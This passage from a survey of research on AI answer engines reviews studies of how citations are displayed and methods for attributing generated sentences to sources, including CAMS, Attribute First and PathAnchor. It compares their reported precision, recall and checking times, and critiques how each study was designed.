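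The display of sources affects how people use them. He and Liu (2026), in *Seeing to Think?*, had 372 people write a short argumentative essay with help from an AI system. Each person had to cite at least four different sources and saw them in one of four displays:

| Display of sources | Times a participant opened a source | Total reading time (seconds) | Citations in the essay |
|---|---|---|---|
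| List that opens on request | 4.5 | 69 | 5.4 |
| Card that appears on hovering | 1.2 | 23 | 5.4 |
| List below each reply | 2.2 | 41 | 5.5 |
| Sidebar aligned with the text | 2.6 | 52 | 5.5 |

All four groups cited about the same number of sources, but those with hover cards opened a source only 1.2 times on average. They must have relied on the card's short extract for most of their citations. An extract may be enough to check a simple fact, but it can leave out a qualification or part of a combined claim.

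The sidebar seemed to help most when there were many sources. An AI judge scored how well each essay combined its sources, and He and Liu modelled how these scores changed with the number of citations in the AI's replies. Their coefficients imply that scores were higher with the sidebar than with the list that opens on request when there were more than about 22 citations, and lower when there were fewer. Participants saw about 26 on average, so the typical benefit was small. The study didn't test whether any display helped people notice unsupported statements.

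### A lab study of more informative citations

Interviewees in *When Should I Trust This?* (2026) suggested showing relevant excerpts, because opening a source could feel like too much effort. In *Attribution Gradients*, Kambhamettu, Hwang and colleagues (2026) built a more elaborate version of this idea for answers based on scientific papers. When a reader clicks a cited sentence, the tool splits it into atomic claims and shows excerpts that support or contradict each one. The reader can open the paper at the highlighted passage and, if the passage cites another study, see excerpts from that study too.

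The excerpts can come from any source cited in the answer, because Kambhamettu and colleagues often found important evidence for a sentence in sources cited for other sentences. A reader who checked only that sentence's citations would have missed it.

They tested the tool with 15 doctoral, medical and master's students. Each student spent ten minutes examining one claim with the tool and ten minutes examining a different claim with ChatDOC, a program for asking questions about documents. ChatDOC had the same papers. The researchers varied which program came first and did not reveal which one they had designed. Afterwards, the students rewrote each claim from memory to reflect the evidence, and a doctoral student graded the results without knowing which program they had used:

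| Measure | Attribution Gradients | ChatDOC |
|---|---|---|
| Overall grade | 4.00 | 2.87 |
| Faithfulness to the evidence | 4.00 | 2.87 |
| Specificity of the evidence | 3.80 | 2.40 |
| Quantity of evidence | 3.33 | 2.60 |
| Evidence correctly recognised (%) | 51.3 | 17.3 |

All these differences were statistically significant except the one for quantity of evidence. Eight of the rewritten claims included both supporting and contradicting evidence, and six of those came from students using Attribution Gradients. The tool's separate display of contradictions may have helped, since all six had opened or filtered for contradicting excerpts.

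The last row overstates the advantage. It comes from a test of whether students could say if particular findings had appeared in their sources. The researchers chose those findings using their own tool, Attribution Gradients, so students who used it were more likely to have seen them. The researchers also counted "I don't recall" as wrong, and students gave that reply 39% of the time after using Attribution Gradients and 60% after using ChatDOC. When students gave a definite answer, they were right about 84% of the time with Attribution Gradients and 43% with ChatDOC. The grades for the rewritten claims are better evidence, although they depend on one grader.

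A small study like this can show that a design helps motivated readers. Every student used both programs, so differences in ability are unlikely to explain the result, and the effect was large enough to detect with 15 people. But the study tested the whole tool at once, so it can't show which part helped. It also shows little about everyday use, because the students were experienced readers of research, and the researchers gave them a tutorial and told them to get ready to explain the claim to a colleague. The researchers also prepared the papers in advance, partly by hand, because their software was too slow for a live answer engine.

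Time is another obstacle to checking. In *Synthetic Sources?*, answers with in-text citations had nine on average. If each citation belonged to a different claim, checking them all at ten minutes per claim would take an hour and a half. People in the Pew panel rarely opened even one source. Unlike a lab study, the panel's browsing records capture ordinary behaviour, but they don't show whether a different layout would have changed it.

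## Trials of methods for citing several sources

If changing one step of an answer engine makes its citations support its answers better, that step was probably part of the problem. This inference is weaker when a method changes several steps at once or deletes bad sentences instead of preventing them, and most of the methods in this section do at least one of these. Hirsch and colleagues tried two fixes on AI-Q that left most of the system unchanged, and each raised citation recall from 64.5% to about 70%. Other researchers have rebuilt more of the process.

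### Choosing the passages first

A model that cites as it writes has to produce a sentence and identify its source at the same time. *Attribute First, then Generate* (Slobodkin, Hirsch and colleagues, 2024) describes a method that chooses the sources first. The model picks short passages from the documents, groups those that belong in one sentence, and then writes a sentence from each group. The passages in the group become the sentence's citation.

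They compared this with ALCE's approach, in which the model cites whole documents as it writes. Both versions ran on Gemini, and people judged the results:

| Task and measure | Citing while writing | Choosing passages first |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries: sentences with full support (%) | 89.3 | 79.9 |
| Summaries: seconds to check | 47 | 22 |
| Questions: sentences with full support (%) | 87.6 | 94.4 |
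| Questions: seconds to check | 59 | 35 |

The drop on summaries is less serious than it looks, because about 42% of the 109 sentences that the annotators rejected had partial support. The missing detail was often in the same source sentence as the cited passage or in the one next to it. The model had used this nearby text without citing it, and a link to the whole document would have covered it.

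The gain on questions may be larger than the table suggests. The model that cited while writing left 26.9% of its sentences without a citation, and the annotators almost certainly didn't count those as failures when they scored it at 87.6%. Counting them would lower its score to about 64%. Most of the improvement would then come from citing every sentence.

Missing citations also explain much of the gain in a later version of the idea. *GenerationPrograms* (Wan, Hirsch and colleagues, 2025) had GPT-4o write a short computer program that lists which source sentences to paraphrase, shorten or merge. Running the program produces the answer and cites every source sentence used. F<sub>1</sub> for citations rose from 62.7% to 87.1% on ALCE's ambiguous questions and from 63.8% to 94.4% on summaries of several documents. In both tests, the ordinary method left about a quarter of sentences uncited,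 which limited its recall to about 75%, while the new method left none uncited. Answers to the ambiguous questions became slightly less complete, containing 41.0% of the expected short answers instead of 44.0%.

### One fact in three news articles

When two articles report the same fact, neither of these methods records that the passages match. CAMS, a system that Guan (2026), in *Attributable by Construction*, built for summarising news, does. One of Guan's examples is a set of articles about a drug recall that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had placed in Class I, its most severe category. The fact passes through five steps:

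1. **Extraction.** A language model splits each article into atomic claims and copies the exact words behind each one. One article yields "the FDA classified the recall as Class I", and another yields "regulators designated the action a Class I recall". Ordinary software then finds those words in the article and stores their position, because language models are bad at counting positions. If it can't find them, it discards the claim.
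2. **Grouping.** CAMS looks for claims in different articles that have the same meaning, and merges them only if each follows from the other. Here the two claims join a third, from another article, in one group with three passages. The two-way check is necessary because claims such as "30 killed" and "47 killed" look alike to software that measures similarity. CAMS also flags contradictions. In this case the company blamed a supplier for the impurity, while FDA investigators blamed the company's own plant in Ohio.
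3. **Selection.** CAMS scores each group for importance, which depends partly on how many articles report the claim, and for how well the quotes support it. It marks down groups that repeat what it has already chosen.
4. **Rewriting.** The language model receives the chosen claims with labels such as "g4" and must end each sentence with the labels of the groups it used. A stored table turns "g4" into links to all three passages.
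5. **Verification.** Another model checks whether the linked passages support the sentence as a whole and each fact in it. If they don't, CAMS attempts up to two repairs and then deletes the sentence.

An ordinary model given the same articles cited one passage for its summary. That passage did not contain the summary's advice to patients, which came from a different article. The summary also left out the FDA's finding about the Ohio plant.

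A model often leaves out such disagreements when it combines articles. On 245 news stories with known conflicts between sources, CAMS presented both sides of 61% of the conflicts, compared with 22% for Attribute First and 18% for the ordinary model.

### Finding every source of a fact

Guan's main test removed the writing altogether. Each system received 450 statements from existing summaries, all with support in at least two articles according to human annotators, and had to find the supporting passages. Recall here is the share of the correct sources that a system found, and precision is the share of its cited sources that were correct:

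| Method | Precision (%) | Recall (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Always cite two documents | 55 | 57 |
| Attribute First | 61 | 38 |
| CAMS without grouping | 62 | 31 |
| CAMS | 75 | 64 |
| CAMS with perfect claims supplied | 89 | 81 |

CAMS's recall was 26 points higher than Attribute First's (95% interval: 21 to 31 points). The systems missed sources even though they already had the right articles and a correct statement, so matching a statement to all its sources is evidently difficult in itself.

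The first row is a control that adds the passage from the second most promising document to every citation, whether or not the passage supports the statement. This finds many sources but is wrong almost half the time, so CAMS's recall can't come merely from citing more. Grouping is the most important step in this test, because removing it cut recall to 31%. That is lower than the recall of Attribute First, which sometimes picks passages from several articles by chance.

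However, the test mainly covers redundant support. CAMS merges claims only when they mean the same thing, so the extra sources that grouping finds are mostly redundant. For example, any one of the three articles would support the sentence about the Class I recall. The Beyoncé subtraction needs two different facts, which grouping doesn't bring together. Some of the 450 statements may also need different facts from several sources, but Guan doesn't separate them.

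Results on finished summaries fit this reading. Finding a second source for a fact that already has one doesn't raise citation recall as ALCE and the 2023 audit define it, and on that measure CAMS led Attribute First by only three points:

| Method | Citation recall (%) | Citation precision (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model, citing passages | 70 | 59 |
| Attribute First | 78 | 76 |
| CAMS | 81 | 84 |

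### Citing before or after writing

CAMS, Attribute First and the program-based method all choose sources before writing. To test whether this order matters, Guan built a version of CAMS that used the same claims, groups and selection but wrote its sentences without labels and searched the groups for citations afterwards. Precision fell from 84% to 79%, and recall from 81% to 78%. Guan considers this a negative result because CAMS kept most of its accuracy. But the test set had more than 5,000 groups of articles, so the five-point difference in precision is probably not due to chance, and the order may matter a little.

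The order had a clearer effect on missing citations. When the system added citations after writing the answer, 11% of its sentences received none. The cited sentences averaged 1.3 passages per claim instead of 1.8, because the search tended to select a single best match. In *Generation-Time vs. Post-hoc Citation*, Saxena, Padia and colleagues (2025) compared the two orders on four other datasets and found a trade-off between how much of an answer had citations and how often the citations were correct. Search quality mattered most with either order.

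Checking the finished text is a weaker remedy on its own. When Guan ran CAMS's verification step on the ordinary model's summaries, citation precision rose only from 59% to 64%, while their score for covering important content fell from 0.66 to 0.49. In CAMS, the same step raised precision from 77% to 84% and barely changed coverage. The step could usually repair a citation in CAMS, but in the ordinary summaries it often had to delete the sentence.

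### What CAMS guarantees

Every sentence that CAMS produces can be traced to at least one passage in a source. This is true no matter how weak the language model is, because the software discards any claim whose quote it can't find in the source and any sentence without a valid label.

The passage may still fail to support the sentence. Guan measured errors at several steps:

- About 6% of claims did not follow from their own quotes, even after filtering.
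- When the model rewrote claims to make sense on their own, 12% gained a wrong name, time, place or similar detail.
- The software located 4% of quotes at the wrong occurrence of the same words.
- About 3% of the groupings merged claims that should have stayed apart.

These rates come from different samples, so they don't add up to a total. Human judges found full support for 89% of CAMS's claims. A system that attached a random passage to every sentence would meet the same guarantee. Guan accepts that the guarantee is easy to provide, and argues that this makes it dependable. The guarantee helps most with the most common fault in the methods above, sentences with no citation.

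### Time saved and time spent

Guan measured checking time with three graduate students, who judged the same number of claims from each of three systems, 255 per system. They saw each claim with only its cited text and did not know which system had produced it. The study mixed the systems together and varied their order, so that practice would speed up all three equally. It paid by the hour, which removed any reward for rushing. The last two columns below come from separate measurements of the cost of producing a summary:

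| Method | Claims with full support (%) | Seconds to check a claim | Seconds to write a summary | Relative cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model, citing passages | 68 | 31 | 10 | 1 |
| Attribute First | 82 | 14 | 28 | 2.5 |
| CAMS | 89 | 9 | 75 | 8 |

Students checked CAMS's citations 3.4 times as fast as the ordinary model's, but most of the saving came from citing less text. Attribute First saved 17 of the 22 seconds that CAMS did. CAMS's citations were even shorter, at 22 tokens (words or parts of words) per claim against Attribute First's 34, so grouping may not explain the other five seconds. The students couldn't open the rest of an article, and a reader who wanted to check whether the next paragraph qualified the quote would need longer.

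Guan estimates that the time saved in checking about three claims makes up for the extra 65 seconds of computing. Compared with Attribute First, CAMS takes 47 seconds longer and saves five seconds per claim, so a reader would have to check ten claims to save time overall. These calculations treat a second of waiting as equal to a second of reading, which may be unfair to CAMS in legal or medical work, where an expert's time is expensive. In everyday search, people open a cited source in only about 1% of visits to a page with an AI Overview, so neither method would often save more time than it adds.

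CAMS also needs more computation as the number of documents grows, since it has to extract claims from each one. Guan measured this computation on groups that averaged 2.8 articles of about 430 words each, far less text than a deep research system reads.

### Questions that span several papers

Unlike news articles about one event, which repeat one another, scientific papers on related topics often contribute different facts. *PathAnchor* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tested six systems on 120 questions about flexible sensors made from conductive fibres. Half of the questions needed one paper and half needed several, so this is one of the few trials that directly compare single-source and combined answers. An AI judge scored each answer for correctness, use of evidence, completeness, and whether it stated what the evidence didn't show.

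All six systems did worse on questions that needed several papers. PathAnchor, the researchers' own system, scored highest, but its score fell from 91.9% on single-paper questions to 73.3% on multi-paper ones. Its unsupported claims rose from 0.58 to 1.95 per answer, and those of the runner-up, which used the model Kimi K3, rose from 0.82 to 2.23. Longer answers could account for some of this. But length alone would explain PathAnchor's increase only if its multi-paper answers made more than three times as many claims as its single-paper ones. Its instructions allow at most seven claims per answer, so the single-paper answers would have to average about two, which seems too few.

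PathAnchor uses an index of 13,689 papers. For each paper, the index records a path from a material to a sensor, then to the signal the sensor produces, and then to a use for that signal, with links to the evidence for each step. A language model can search these paths, trace them and open the original passages, using up to six tool calls.

To test the value of the paths, Chen and colleagues built a second version with the same model, papers and passages, but with the concepts in no particular order:

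| Measure | Unordered concepts | Paths |
|---|---|---|
| Needed sources found (%) | 61.3 | 82.9 |
| Answers in which every claim cites a passage the model opened (%) | 69.2 | 90.0 |
| Average tool calls | 4.79 | 3.88 |
| Runs that used all six calls (%) | 37.5 | 6.7 |

Both versions could open the same text, so the way the index organises evidence affected both the search and the citing. However, a claim that cites an opened passage may still lack support. The table also pools the two kinds of question, so it can't show whether paths narrow the gap between them. They might, because in a separate test of search rankings, paths improved the ranking score by 0.089 on multi-paper questions and by 0.042 on single-paper ones, though the second figure could be due to chance. An engine for the open web couldn't easily copy the method, because someone would first have to decide what a useful path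 looks like in every subject.

### Rewarding the use of several sources

Training a model to cite better adds no steps when it answers a question. Zhao and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B using their four-billion-parameter judge, which checks whether an answer's sources are independent and whether they conflict. Qwen3-8B always worked from a fixed set of retrieved pages, and its reward depended on how many of the judge's checks the answer passed. A different judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro, rated answers to 512 questions on a scale from 1 to 7. The average rating rose from 2.83 before training to 4.19 after it.

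| First problem found | Answers before training | Answers after training |
|---|---|---|
| No relevant citation (1) | 186 | 20 |
| Only one supporting source (2) | 42 | 4 |
| Sources share one origin (3) | 123 | 172 |
| Conflict between sources missed (4) | 63 | 110 |
| Evidence combined or credited badly (5) | 53 | 123 |
| Conflicting sources weighed badly (6) | 20 | 33 |
| None (7) | 25 | 50 |

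Much of the improvement came from more answers citing at least one relevant page. Among answers that did so, the average rose only from 3.88 to 4.32. The share of answers with no problem doubled, but only to about 10%. The model couldn't search again, so this kind of training can't help when all the retrieved pages repeat one press release. The reward also didn't depend on whether answers were correct, so the experiment doesn't show whether using evidence better made answers less accurate.

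The judge scored about 100,000 answers during training, and on the researchers' benchmark it generated roughly 2,100 tokens per answer. Scoring that many answers takes a lot of computation, but a developer does it only once, while CAMS repeats its extra work for every summary.

The reward favours redundant support, meaning several sources for one claim. *Chaining the Evidence* (2026) describes a reward closer to distributed support. It splits a complex question into single steps and requires the agent to identify the missing link at each step, cite a correct source for it, and connect the steps to the final answer. For the writer born in Bonn, an agent would need one source for the birthplace and another for the state Bonn is in. Agents trained this way did better on several search benchmarks than agents rewarded only for correct final answers.

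### Claims that no source makes

Most of these methods help keep a fact linked to its source, but they do less for derived claims. CAMS could store Beyoncé's 35 wins and her three with Destiny's Child as two claims, and cite both after the figure 32. But none of its steps performs the subtraction or is designed to check it, and if the verification model failed to follow the arithmetic, CAMS would delete a correct sentence. Attribute First can likewise cite both passages for one sentence without checking whether they support its conclusion. The reward in *Chaining the Evidence* suits derived claims better because it requires a source for every link in the chain of evidence.

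When PathAnchor combines findings from several papers, it labels the combination as its own. One question was whether a protective mouthguard could also use a particular thin film to measure how much it bends. One paper had measured how well a mouthguard absorbed impact, and another had measured how the film responded to stretching. PathAnchor cited the matching paper for each result and described the combined device as an untested proposal, so readers can see which parts of the answer have a source.

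These methods help less with claims of completeness. PathAnchor ends its answers with a note on what the opened passages did not establish. This is more honest than leaving the gap unmentioned, but it doesn't rule out evidence elsewhere. Zhao and colleagues' trained judge is meant to penalise answers that extend a finding about early-stage patients to all patients. But it checks only the retrieved pages, so it could accept a list of ten prizewinners as complete if none of those pages named the eleventh. CAMS favours claims that many articles repeat, which may make it more likely to omit a name that appears in only one. None of these methods makes an engine look for an official total to compare with its list.
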